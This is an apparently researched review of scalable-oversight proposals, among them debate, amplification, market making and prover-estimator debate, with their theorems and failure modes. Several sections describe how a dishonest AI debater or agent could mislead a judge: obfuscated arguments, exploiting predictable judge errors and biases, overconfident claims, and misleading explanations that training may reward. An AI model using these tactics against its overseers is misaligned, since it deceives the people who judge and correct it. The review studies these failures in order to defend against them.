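Shah thinks the other schemes are easier to analyze. He believes one can prove that self-play in Irving and colleagues' debate game converges to an equilibrium, because the game is zero-sum. He also expects that one can prove imitative amplification would learn the right number of coins, because counting them involves no circular questions. Even if debate converges, whether its equilibrium is honest depends on the judge.

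### When to stop the exchange

M's target in market making also depends on when H gives a final opinion. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2023 survey, describes a version with a fixed number of rounds, in which M learns to predict H's opinion after the last round, whether or not H has finished thinking. Hubinger prefers to continue until M's predictions stop changing.

Some questions may take far longer to settle than anything in the training data. One commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have since argued about this for centuries, and an opinion formed after a few rounds might depend mostly on what that person already believed. Training could leave out questions that don't settle in time, but M would then have to extrapolate if asked them after training. Hubinger says he can't predict what M would do, because that depends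 on how neural networks generalize.

A practical stopping rule also has to define "stop changing". Under the 0.2 threshold that Gho and colleagues use, predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 count as settled even though they are still rising. A settled prediction also isn't necessarily more accurate. In their tests, which involved no training, the model gpt-oss-20b was less accurate at the end of the exchange than at the start on four of the five question sets.

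### All the arguments or the best two positions

Hubinger claims that market making should come closer than debate to H's considered opinion. In debate, H hears the case for only the two most convincing positions, whereas in market making H should hear every potentially convincing one. A yes-or-no question has only two positions, so this advantage can appear only when a question has more than two possible answers.

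The judge reads only two cases, but debate still takes more than two answers into account. An agent that considers defending Alaska has to be ready for an opponent who answers Bali, Hawaii or anywhere else. With optimal play, the first agent therefore chooses its answer by how well it holds up against every rival answer.

The two schemes can still give different results if the judge's verdicts form a cycle. Suppose Alaska beats Bali in 60% of debates, Bali beats Hawaii in 60%, and Hawaii beats Alaska in 60%. Then no destination is the hardest to beat. If the agents have to answer at the same time, their best strategy is to name each destination a third of the time, so the user gets an arbitrary answer. A judge who heard about all three together might have a clear favorite, and M would learn to predict it.

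However, H hears every argument only if they all fit in the transcript. In the coin example, H saw 20 of the 1,000 coins. Shah also points out that the adversary chooses the arguments that are most persuasive in a particular direction, which may not be the most relevant. A debate judge hears about fewer positions in a transcript of the same length, but the hope is that the winning answer would hold up against an exponentially larger tree of arguments. Market making's advantage is therefore most plausible for questions with many possible answers and short arguments for each.

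Hubinger does not hold the claim very strongly. He notes that in both schemes a false argument might convince H more than any true one. Market making appeals to him mainly because it gets a result similar to debate's by a method that is easier to combine with myopia.

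## Whether debate asks less of decomposition than amplification does

In imitative amplification, the human has to find useful subquestions. A debate judge only has to follow the ones that the debaters bring up. Rohin Shah made this difference precise in a comment under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* by stating two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis:

- Strong version: for any question, the human can either answer it correctly without help, or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right answer.
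- Weak version: for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of subquestions that supports this answer. The human can verify the answers at the ends of the branches, and can verify each answer higher up by assuming that the answers just below it are correct. The human also never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

One of Harth's examples, the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, shows how much the two versions can differ. One way to prove it is to take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. For the list 3, 5, 7 this gives 106, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors, 2 and 53, must be missing from the list. Most people who remember school arithmetic can check these steps, but many of them would never think of multiplying the primes and adding one. For such a person,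 the weak version holds for this question, but the strong version may not.

Amplification relies on the strong version because M's training targets are the answers the human puts together. If the human asks unhelpful subquestions, M learns to reproduce the poor answer that results. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human might eventually delegate the choice of subquestions to a very sophisticated M. But M would also have to learn this skill from the assisted human, so somebody in the tree still has to think of building a new prime.

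The human could also try every possible split until one works. Shah therefore says that whether the weak version implies the strong one depends on how much computation the human may use.

### Why an honest debater wins

According to Shah, debate needs only the weak version, together with debaters that are powerful enough to find the tree. He supports this with a short proof about a debate of unlimited length in which the players take turns. The honest first player uses the following strategy:

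1. It states the correct answer, along with the subquestions at the top of the tree and their answers.
2. The opponent either concedes or disputes one of these subanswers.
3. The first player defends the disputed subanswer in the same way, using the next level of the tree.
4. Each dispute moves the debate one level down. Because the tree is finite, the debate eventually reaches the end of a branch, where the judge verifies the first player's answer.

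The honest first player therefore always wins. No other strategy can do better, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for the first player. If the players move at the same time, an honest player has at least an even chance of winning, by a similar argument, and that is the most anyone can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

The proof requires a finite tree, but the weak version as first stated does not guarantee one. Shah later said that it should. Real debates also have a length limit, so for the proof to apply to them, every question would need a tree no deeper than that limit. Shah presumes that some questions have no such tree.

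The condition that the judge never accepts a wrong answer from correct subanswers matters when a player lies. In the eight-number example, a debater who claims a total of 33 must give a false sum for at least one half of the list, which the opponent can dispute. But if the judge mistakenly accepts that 9 and 22 make 33, the liar can give the correct sum for both halves, and the opponent has no false subanswer to dispute.

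The opponent must also respond to a specific subclaim. Abram Demski objected that the opponent could avoid this under the original rules, which let players say whatever they like. In his example, the honest player argues that 2 + 2 is 4 because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The opponent disputes none of this but claims that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. The reasoning is valid but the premise that 2 + 3 is 6 is false. The opponent can defend that premise by claiming that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on without end. If the judge could not check the sums directly, the debate might never reach a contradiction.

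Shah preferred the later rules by Barnes and colleagues, in which the players object to each other's arguments. Demski pointed out that these rules conservatively let the dishonest player choose which objection the debate pursues, so that player could still lead the debate into its own endless argument. Shah suggested exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work, and Demski agreed that this would not be hard to arrange.

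### Checking a tree and finding one

Harth gives a parallel formulation based on an idealized debate. An explanation of a claim is a list of statements, one of which says that the others together imply the claim. Anyone who rejects the claim must therefore reject at least one statement on the list. The first agent answers the question and explains its answer, and the second agent points to one of the statements. The first agent then either explains that statement in turn or ends the debate, and if it ends the debate, the judge tries to verify the statement. The first agent wins only if the judge succeeds, so if the judge is only 80% confident, the second agent wins.

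Harth assigns each statement s a difficulty d(s), which measures how hard it is for this particular judge to verify. The scale sets the hardest statement the judge can manage at 1. The first agent looks for a tree T whose hardest endpoint is as easy as possible, because the second agent will steer the debate to that endpoint. An honest first agent can therefore win if

min over T of (max over endpoints s of T of d(s)) ≤ 1.

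For example, suppose one tree has endpoints with difficulties 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3, and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The first tree is easier on average, but the first agent should choose the second, because the judge can verify every endpoint in it. Harth proves that the condition holds exactly when the first agent can explain the answer, in one or more stages, using statements that the judge can verify. The condition covers only an honest first agent, and does not rule out a dishonest one also winning.

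Harth's corresponding hypothesis for HCH is that HCH answers the question correctly. He tried to formalize it further but concluded that this was impossible, because HCH's answer depends mostly on the human's own choices. He compares an honest debater to a professor who already knows a result and looks for the clearest way to prove it, and HCH to a student who still has to discover it. If the people in HCH could consult an oracle that told them how to split each question, HCH and ideal debate would be almost the same.

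Without such an oracle, a person may miss a simple explanation. In one of Harth's toy models, the person can examine only 100 randomly chosen explanations. If there are 10,000 and only one is simple enough to use, the person finds it 1% of the time.

The person could ask others in the tree for a good subquestion, but Harth expects this to help little, because people tend to find good subquestions by working on earlier ones. Someone choosing a present for a friend might start with the friend's hobbies, then realize that the friend knows more about hobby equipment than they do. A better question is then what the friend would like but knows less about. A person in HCH with only an hour can repeat this process a limited number of times. Harth therefore leans towards thinking that HCH would not be superintelligent, and is cautiously optimistic about debate. His argument rests mostly on introspection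 and examples, not on tests of decomposition with people.

Harth also excludes brute-force search, since no trained model could imitate it. One commenter doubted this. If everyone in the tree consults two others, 99 levels of splitting give a tree of about 10³⁰ people, and amplification with perfect distillation would need only 99 rounds to approximate it. The commenter argued that reasoning on this scale would look nothing like one person's thinking, and that something closer to brute force might be feasible. As in the chess example, M would still need a quicker way of getting the same answers.

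The weak version is easiest to believe in mathematics. Harth splits a linear algebra proof into seven claims. One of them needs only school algebra to check, and just two require explaining concepts from the field. Another commenter doubted that such a strict test would work outside mathematics, because the judge would have to be certain that the final statement is completely true.

### Demski's attempt to do without factored cognition

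Demski was unsure whether HCH is a good standard for answers, and whether debate approximates it. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* he looked for an argument for debate that requires neither to be true. He started from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that if an outcome would violate a person's values, there is always a way to explain to them why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. If the conjecture is true, a human with a reliable source of defeaters could avoid sufficiently bad proposals.

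A model trained to argue against proposals would not be a reliable source of defeaters, because it could learn to talk the human out of almost anything. Demski therefore also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own, and so on. Debate would then give each player a reason to expose the other's bad arguments.

Unlike weak factored cognition, this allows a judge who makes some mistakes, as long as the judge corrects them once somebody explains them well enough. Demski gives the example of a human who uses AI advice to plan a short route through many cities and approves any route that the AI describes as "peaceful" or "democratic", without checking its length. But another commenter pointed out that assuming the human will correct this mistake goes further than Armstrong's conjecture, because the human must also recognize that the explanation applies to the argument in question.

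Demski's judge also evaluates each claim on its merits, without assuming that at least one debater is honest. A commenter objected that many claims might then be false, and that a few false claims are enough to spoil an answer that depends on a large tree. Demski replied by distinguishing statements that no single honest reply can refute from statements that would survive a whole debate. He expected training to produce the first kind more easily, since a liar could lose points on the next turn.

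One reply can show that a proposed route is wrong by pointing out an incorrect distance, but it can't do the same for the claimed result of an exponentially long calculation. Demski's argument therefore covers roughly the problems in NP, and he was unsure whether debate could reach PSPACE.

His scoring gives a player 1 point for a convincing refutation and takes 2 from the other player. It is meant to make honest players concede. In his example, someone asks what to do with $100 they found, and the first model suggests a kitten. The second model objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first model replies that a friend could take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second model concedes. Both models finish with −1 points, so the second would have done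 better to concede at the start, for 0.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward because a debate might end before anyone refutes a lie. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that the opponent refutes every lie if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, a false but convincing objection is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so lying scores slightly higher than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

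Irving and colleagues had warned against giving up the zero-sum game because, if both agents can earn a reward for seeming honest, they could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Demski thought training on each turn separately would prevent this collusion, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other.

Shah had a different objection. The same penalty that deters false objections can also deter true ones. If q is the chance that a liar answers a true refutation with another convincing lie, the refutation is worth

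1 − 2q

points on average. When q is above one half, the honest player does better by conceding and letting the lie stand. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", and later accepted that his scoring would help only in rather strange circumstances.

### Plato's lunch

Shah also argued that Demski had not avoided factored cognition, because his assumptions already imply a form of the weak version. The tree supporting an answer contains the best objection to it and a reply that defeats that objection. Each reply has the same kind of support, until no objection remains. In the vacation example, the best objection to Alaska might be that it is too cold, and the reply might be that the trip is in July. If nothing defeats this reply, the judge can accept Alaska.

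The judge has to trust that no better objection exists. Demski pointed out that the weak version of the hypothesis requires the human to verify such claims, and that a human cannot work out how perfect debaters would play. Shah replied that the claims would be true at equilibrium, and he defined a version of the hypothesis in which the human automatically accepts them. Demski agreed that this made some sense for a human who already has a fully trained debate system, but still did not accept the rest of the derivation.

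His counterexample was the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose the answer is fish, but no evidence survives. "Fish" is correct, but no tree of arguments can support it, because who can refute whom has no bearing on what Plato ate. Demski thought this also showed that the weak version is clearly false as stated, since some correct answers have no convincing argument.

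Shah replied that he was using "correct answer" to mean the answer people would want from an AI system if they knew everything it knew. In this case, the system might say that the question is unanswerable, or guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. A debater who claimed to know more would fail when challenged to prove it.

Demski then supposed that HCH could answer PSPACE problems, which should make its answers correct in any sense relevant to factored cognition. He saw no reason to think that his version of debate could answer them. Shah realized that he had been treating an answer as honest if arguments can justify it until no defeaters remain. Demski accepted that the derivation works if "correct" means something similar, but said that it would then cover only answers that already have a convincing argument and would show little about factored cognition. Shah agreed, and Demski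 recorded in a note for later readers that Shah had conceded that the assumptions don't seem to imply the weak version.

Shah and Demski still disagreed about whether good arguments lack defeaters (convincing replies). Shah thought that at least some must, because if every argument had a defeater, nothing in the game would distinguish honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion could make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski accepted this reasoning but thought it safer to assume that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing reply to anything. He still hoped that lies are harder to find than honest arguments, so that training would settle on honesty before discovering them. Shah agreed that one could argue this way, but Demski thought it would be hard to become confident in the argument's assumptions, and he ended the discussion somewhat less convinced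 by debate than before.

### Who has to find the decomposition

Amplification requires the strong version only when the questioner is human. Irving and colleagues divide amplification into an answerer, a questioner that writes subquestions, and a checker that combines the subanswers. In the basic scheme, the questioner learns by imitating a human. Irving and colleagues also point out that debate still works if finding good subquestions is beyond human ability, for instance because there are too many candidates.

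Debates can also be shallower than amplification trees. Amplification needs a ten-level tree to find the best of 1,024 vacation destinations by comparing two at a time. In debate, one agent names a destination, the other names a better one if it can, and the judge compares the two. This advantage disappears if amplification trains its questioner to expose the answerer's inconsistencies. The human then no longer has to find the subquestions, but the answerer faces an opponent, much as in debate.

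In Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modeling, only the evaluation has to be split into parts. If the user decides what the assistants should check, the scheme relies on a strong hypothesis about evaluation. For example, a user who never thinks to ask whether a novel's ending makes sense may get a novel with an incoherent ending.

If one agent proposes how to divide the evaluation and another criticizes the proposal, the user only has to recognize a good division. This is closer to the weak version. But the user must still be able to tell that nothing important is missing, and an omission is harder to see than a false statement. The critic can help only if it can explain each serious omission to the user, which is close to Demski's assumption about defeaters.

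In market making, the adversary has to find the arguments. If it is not allowed to cite M's predictions, the scheme needs more than the weak version, because the whole supporting tree must also fit in the transcript. If it is allowed to cite them, someone has to give the judge a rule for which citations to accept, to keep out the circular arguments described earlier. The human therefore still does part of the decomposition.

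Debate requires less skill at splitting questions from the human, because the debaters can supply a good tree of subquestions when the human can't find one. But its assumptions are not weaker overall, because the judge still has to check individual steps without accepting false ones, and the debaters have to find the tree, and the flaws in any rival argument, among an enormous number of possibilities. Shah describes debate as making a weaker assumption about the human and, in exchange, a stronger one about the AI.

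The exchange works well for the proof about primes, where a debater that has the proof can present it to a judge who would never have thought of it. It works badly if the judge could split the question unaided but the debaters cannot yet find the answer, whereas amplification can build up to that answer by training on easier questions. It also works badly if a debater can detect that a long argument contains an error but cannot locate it. Debate thus mainly moves the work of decomposition from the human to the models, which helps only if training makes the models better at decomposition than people are.

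## Which failures of judgment each scheme inherits

A good tree of subquestions can still lead to a wrong answer. The judge may get individual steps wrong or find a false argument more convincing than a true one. A long argument may contain an error that no model can locate, and some of what a model has learned may be impossible to explain to the judge.

### Small errors in a large tree

In amplification, one mistake near the bottom of the tree can make the final answer wrong. Suppose a question is split in two repeatedly, ten levels deep, which gives 1,024 simple questions, and the final answer is right only if all the simple answers are. If people get each simple question wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is right only about 36% of the time.

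A debate about the same question ends at just one of the 1,024 simple questions. If the judge's mistakes are random, the judge gets that question wrong 0.1% of the time. But if the judge always gets the same questions wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is among the 1,024, and a debater who can predict the judge's mistakes will steer the debate towards it. Debate therefore tolerates random mistakes much better than predictable ones.

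Recursive reward modeling passes each agent's mistakes into the evaluation of the next. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) also mentions this risk. Predictable mistakes are especially dangerous here, because the agent in training searches for whatever the evaluators overrate. In market making, if H relies on M's predictions about smaller questions, mistakes spread as they do in amplification unless the adversary corrects them. If H may not rely on M, H's own errors add up within a single transcript.

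Redundancy helps against random errors. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three people answer each of the 1,024 questions independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the final answer is right 99.7% of the time. Redundancy doesn't help if all three people share a bias.

Geoffrey Irving discusses such biases in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). If a bias would lead people to the wrong answer even after they worked through the whole tree, amplification and debate don't help, because they are shortcuts to the same result. Irving hopes that some protocols will tolerate certain kinds of bias.

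### False arguments that persuade

Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP that if false arguments can be more persuasive than true ones, debate will have this problem and amplification might. Imitative amplification is less exposed because it never rewards a model for convincing anyone. In approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling, the judge may give the most persuasive answer the highest score, and is protected mainly by help from earlier models.

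Debate and market making reward persuasion directly and rely on the opponent or the adversary to refute false arguments. This fails if the judge finds every refutation less convincing than the original argument. One commenter on the 2025 post imagined a judge who tends to believe claims with a positive tone and doubt those with a negative tone. A debater who writes the subclaims could word them to exploit this bias.

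In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tricks that worked in debates between people, and rules to prevent them. A debater might make several true claims that together suggest something false, so the rules let the opponent dispute which answer the claims support. Another trick is overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

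Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 on the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, this comes to

0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09,

so exaggeration no longer pays.

In the podcast interview, Barnes also suggested banning some kinds of rhetoric, having separate monitors look for suspicious arguments, and not training debaters to be as persuasive as possible. She didn't expect these measures to provide strong assurance. But she thought the prospects would be poor in general if people don't favor the truth even slightly when two equally matched debaters argue.

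### An error that nobody can find

Even a judge who makes no mistakes can reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater cannot say where the opponent's argument fails. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, without finding its factors, so both debaters know the answer. The dishonest debater still claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the dishonest debater splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor.

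The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Suppose the honest debater guesses, and the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two again. If both halves always seem equally likely to contain the factor, the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and even then the remaining range is far too large to search. The debate therefore almost always ends with the judge checking a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins.

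The honest debater can say that the dishonest argument must contain an error somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument, which consists of the test's result and a proof that the test is reliable. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and almost every step of the dishonest one is too, so the judge can't tell the two complicated arguments apart by checking a few steps of each.

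Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding an error in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so the opponent's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. They worried more about their debates on physics questions, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string behaves, where dishonest debaters could construct arguments that looked much like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 claims each when less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim to side with the honest debater.

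They also give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false statement X with two claims, "A" and "if A, then X", where nobody knows whether A is true. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second holds trivially. Exactly one claim is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with another uncertain statement. After ten levels, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. In a real debate, A would have to be relevant enough to sound like something an honest debater might say.

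Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough, or robust enough, for random checks to find an error. If one of 1,024 claims is false, checking 100 of them at random finds it about 10% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the claims are false, checking 20 finds a false claim in 88% of the cases where it fails. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

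Their conclusion also lowers the estimate of what debate can do. The earlier proof that debate with cross-examination can solve problems in NEXP assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think people can trust only answers to problems in MA, a class similar to NP in which the checker may also use random numbers.

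### The prime number question in the other schemes

A comment on Barnes and Christiano's post describes the equivalent problem for amplification, which is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose H asks M whether each of the two ranges contains a factor. M answers no, because this is true of almost every range it has seen, and H concludes that the number is prime. That conclusion becomes M's training target, even if M could have run the fast test and answered correctly. A complete HCH tree would try every possible factor and find the right one, but no real model could reproduce the result of that search.

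The main difference from debate is that nobody in imitative amplification benefits from choosing a bad decomposition. H might ask about the ranges by accident, or ask for a fast test instead. The lack of incentive makes the failure less likely but no easier to notice, since H can't tell a good tree from a bad one without examining all of it.

Barnes and Christiano discuss only debate and amplification, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that other forms of scalable oversight have the problem too. In recursive reward modeling, an agent could claim that the number is prime and list ranges that it says contain no factors. The user's assistants could check some of the ranges and find nothing wrong. If another assistant reports the result of the fast test, the user has to choose between the same two arguments as the debate judge.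 The agent earns reward for a high score, so training could teach it to give such explanations.

In market making, the adversary could present both arguments. If H can't choose between them, M learns to predict a probability near 0.5, so the user can at least see that the arguments didn't settle the question. If H relies on M's predictions about the ranges, M can keep predicting that each range contains no factor. The adversary would be rewarded for naming the factor but can't find it. The proof that market making reaches EXP avoids this problem by assuming that the adversary can find any mistake.

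### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to have the debaters write out their arguments in full, in steps the judge can understand. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime because no smaller number divides it would have to list an impossible number of divisions, while the honest debater only has to write out a fast primality test and the proof that it works. A commenter suggested this in 2020, and the person who replied agreed that it works for arguments short enough to write down.

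*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* turned this idea into theorems in 2023. One covers any calculation that takes T steps, some of which may be human judgments. With cross-examination, the honest debater needs about T log T steps of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million-step calculation, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The number of questions people must answer does not depend on T.

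This version assumes that people always answer the same question the same way. A second theorem allows their answers to vary. For example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of people would call its methods flawed. If the opponent disputes the estimate, several people read the study, and the debater wins if the share who call its methods flawed is close enough to 75%.

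Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long calculation. The theorem therefore limits how much the result may depend on them. If no human answer changes in probability by more than δ, the probability of the final result may change by less than

K × δ,

where K is a constant for that calculation. The number of human judgments grows with K². For a calculation with 10,000 steps, the method therefore saves human effort only if K is well below 100. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this figure. The 2023 work also includes a computer-checked proof of a slightly modified version of this theorem.

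Both theorems require an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and debaters that can accurately predict human judgments. The first requirement adds a lot of work. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model that writes software would have to document why every piece of the code works, whereas in ordinary debate it would have to explain only the part under dispute.

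### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep this advantage without requiring the honest debater to find a hidden error. Alice, the prover, has to defend an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
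3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. This subclaim becomes the current claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. In the last round, a human judges the current claim directly.

In each round, Alice earns reward if Bob's estimate for the current claim disagrees with his estimates for its subclaims in the direction she predicted, and loses reward if it disagrees in the other direction. The last round uses the human's judgment in place of Bob's estimates. Alice also receives an initial reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

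Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, assuming that exactly one of them is false. These estimates are consistent with each other. If the judge checks a subclaim after Alice has called its probability too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of

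0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has therefore defended himself against an obfuscated argument without finding the error.

But Bob could give the same numbers if all ten subclaims were true. His estimate for the main claim would then be completely wrong, while his estimate for each subclaim would be off by only 0.1, so Alice would gain little by challenging any of them. The protocol can't distinguish this true argument from the false one, and it errs on the side of rejecting both.

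To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the claim it supports may have at most a probability

ρ × ε

of being wrong. When a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. When it needs only two out of three, and all three are true, ρ is 1.5.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least

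1/ρ^(d + 1)

over d rounds of subclaims, however much computing power Bob has. This requires that her argument is stable and that she can correctly answer every subclaim in it, and it may fail on a small share of questions. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to about

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d + 1).

This part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice can't benefit from giving an unstable argument. Together, the two parts give Alice a reason to answer correctly whenever she can find a stable argument.

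In the earlier example of six levels with three subclaims each, random guessing finds the one error about once in 729 debates. If ρ is 1.5, prover-estimator debate needs about 11 debates to provide a useful training signal, again ignoring constant factors. If ρ is 3, as when every subclaim has to be true, this advantage disappears.

Bob's work is also moderate only if each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on it includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but it constructs his reply with a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers. Training still has to find such a Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy.

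The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three researchers who later joined the project corrected this, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

### How far the new protocols go

In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that one can always avoid accepting false arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty is accepting the true ones. She didn't think the protocol solves the original examples. The proof that the fast prime test works, for instance, probably needs all of its steps.

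Stable arguments should be easier to find when a claim has several independent pieces of evidence, as in much of science. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that enough independent evidence always allows a stable argument. But the judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters provide proofs for a computer to check, and using prover-estimator debate only for less precise claims.

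Barnes sees two other reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, or a better protocol might recognize when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any error in it. The two arguments about RSA-2048 differ in this respect, because a mathematician can quickly tell whether a step in a proof looks wrong but has no such sense of which range contains a factor.

The theorem also assumes that Bob can use everything Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the debaters should be the same or similar models, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. Biased judges remain a separate problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists both good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as requirements.

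Guan and Hou tested whether small language models could learn prover-estimator debate by training models with one, three and eight billion parameters on reading comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover mostly earned negative rewards and hardly changed during training. The larger models didn't clearly improve either. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

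Guan and Hou attribute their results to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. There are also simpler possible explanations, including the small models, short debates and unreliable labels. They trained Bob to make accurate estimates, which isn't quite the same as training Bob to win the game. They also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so the protocol's resistance to obfuscation remains untested. They don't regard the results as refuting the protocol.

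The single-prover methods in *How to Avoid Debate* need few human judgments when a conclusion is robust. If the conclusion holds even if up to a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong, one of these methods needs on the order of 1/ε judgments, or about 100 if ε is 1%. If a single wrong judgment could change the conclusion, the judge would have to check every judgment.

### Knowledge without an argument

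All of these protocols require the model to be able to argue for its answer. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained from patterns in data. A model that has seen data from thousands of transit systems might correctly predict that few people will use a proposed line, without being able to explain the prediction.

In a debate, the model could claim that its prediction rule worked on all its past data. As Barnes told Filan, it is unclear how a judge could check this without going through the data again. In imitative amplification, H has no reason to trust the prediction, so M's training target may leave it out. In market making, the prediction doesn't change H's opinion, so M learns to predict what H would think without it.

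Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling have an advantage when the user can see the results. The agent can use what it knows without explaining it, and the user can reward it for a plan that works. They lose that advantage if the plan takes ten years to show results, because the user then has to judge the agent's reasons.

According to Barnes, even a protocol that could handle long and unstable arguments wouldn't be enough, because a model may have learned things that can't be supported by any argument people could understand. Barnes and Christiano suggest addressing this gap with a different approach, called learning the prior or imitative generalization. It aims to make the patterns a model learns from data trustworthy in general, so that the judge doesn't have to verify each prediction.

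The table sets out the four failures, with "proved" reserved for results that follow from a theorem under its stated assumptions.

| Failure | Amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling | Market making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that compound | Conjectured: errors grow with the size of the tree | Proved: the honest side can win despite varying human answers if K is small. Conjectured: predictable mistakes still decide debates | Conjectured: errors pass from each agent to the next | Conjectured: errors spread if H relies on M's predictions |
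| Persuasive false arguments | Conjectured: imitation is less exposed than approval | Conjectured: occurs unless the opponent can refute them convincingly | Conjectured: occurs if the assistants miss them | Conjectured: occurs unless the adversary can refute them convincingly |
| Obfuscated arguments | Conjectured: occurs when H asks questions M can't answer | Proved: avoidable for arguments that debaters can write out in full, or that are stable and have subclaims the prover can answer. Conjectured: many important questions have neither kind | Conjectured: occurs, and training may encourage it | Conjectured: occurs when the adversary can't find M's mistakes |
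| Knowledge the model can't convey | Conjectured: imitation loses it, while approval can use it if results are visible | Conjectured: mostly lost | Conjectured: usable if results are visible | Conjectured: mostly lost |

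## Inner alignment risk and training cost compared

The failures of judgment described so far could all occur even if the trained model pursued exactly what training rewards. A model may also learn a different objective, and a scheme that prevents this may cost too much to use. Hubinger therefore compares schemes on four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A scheme is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a model with it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger includes the last two criteria because doing nothing would also be safe, but would not make anyone else's AI safer.

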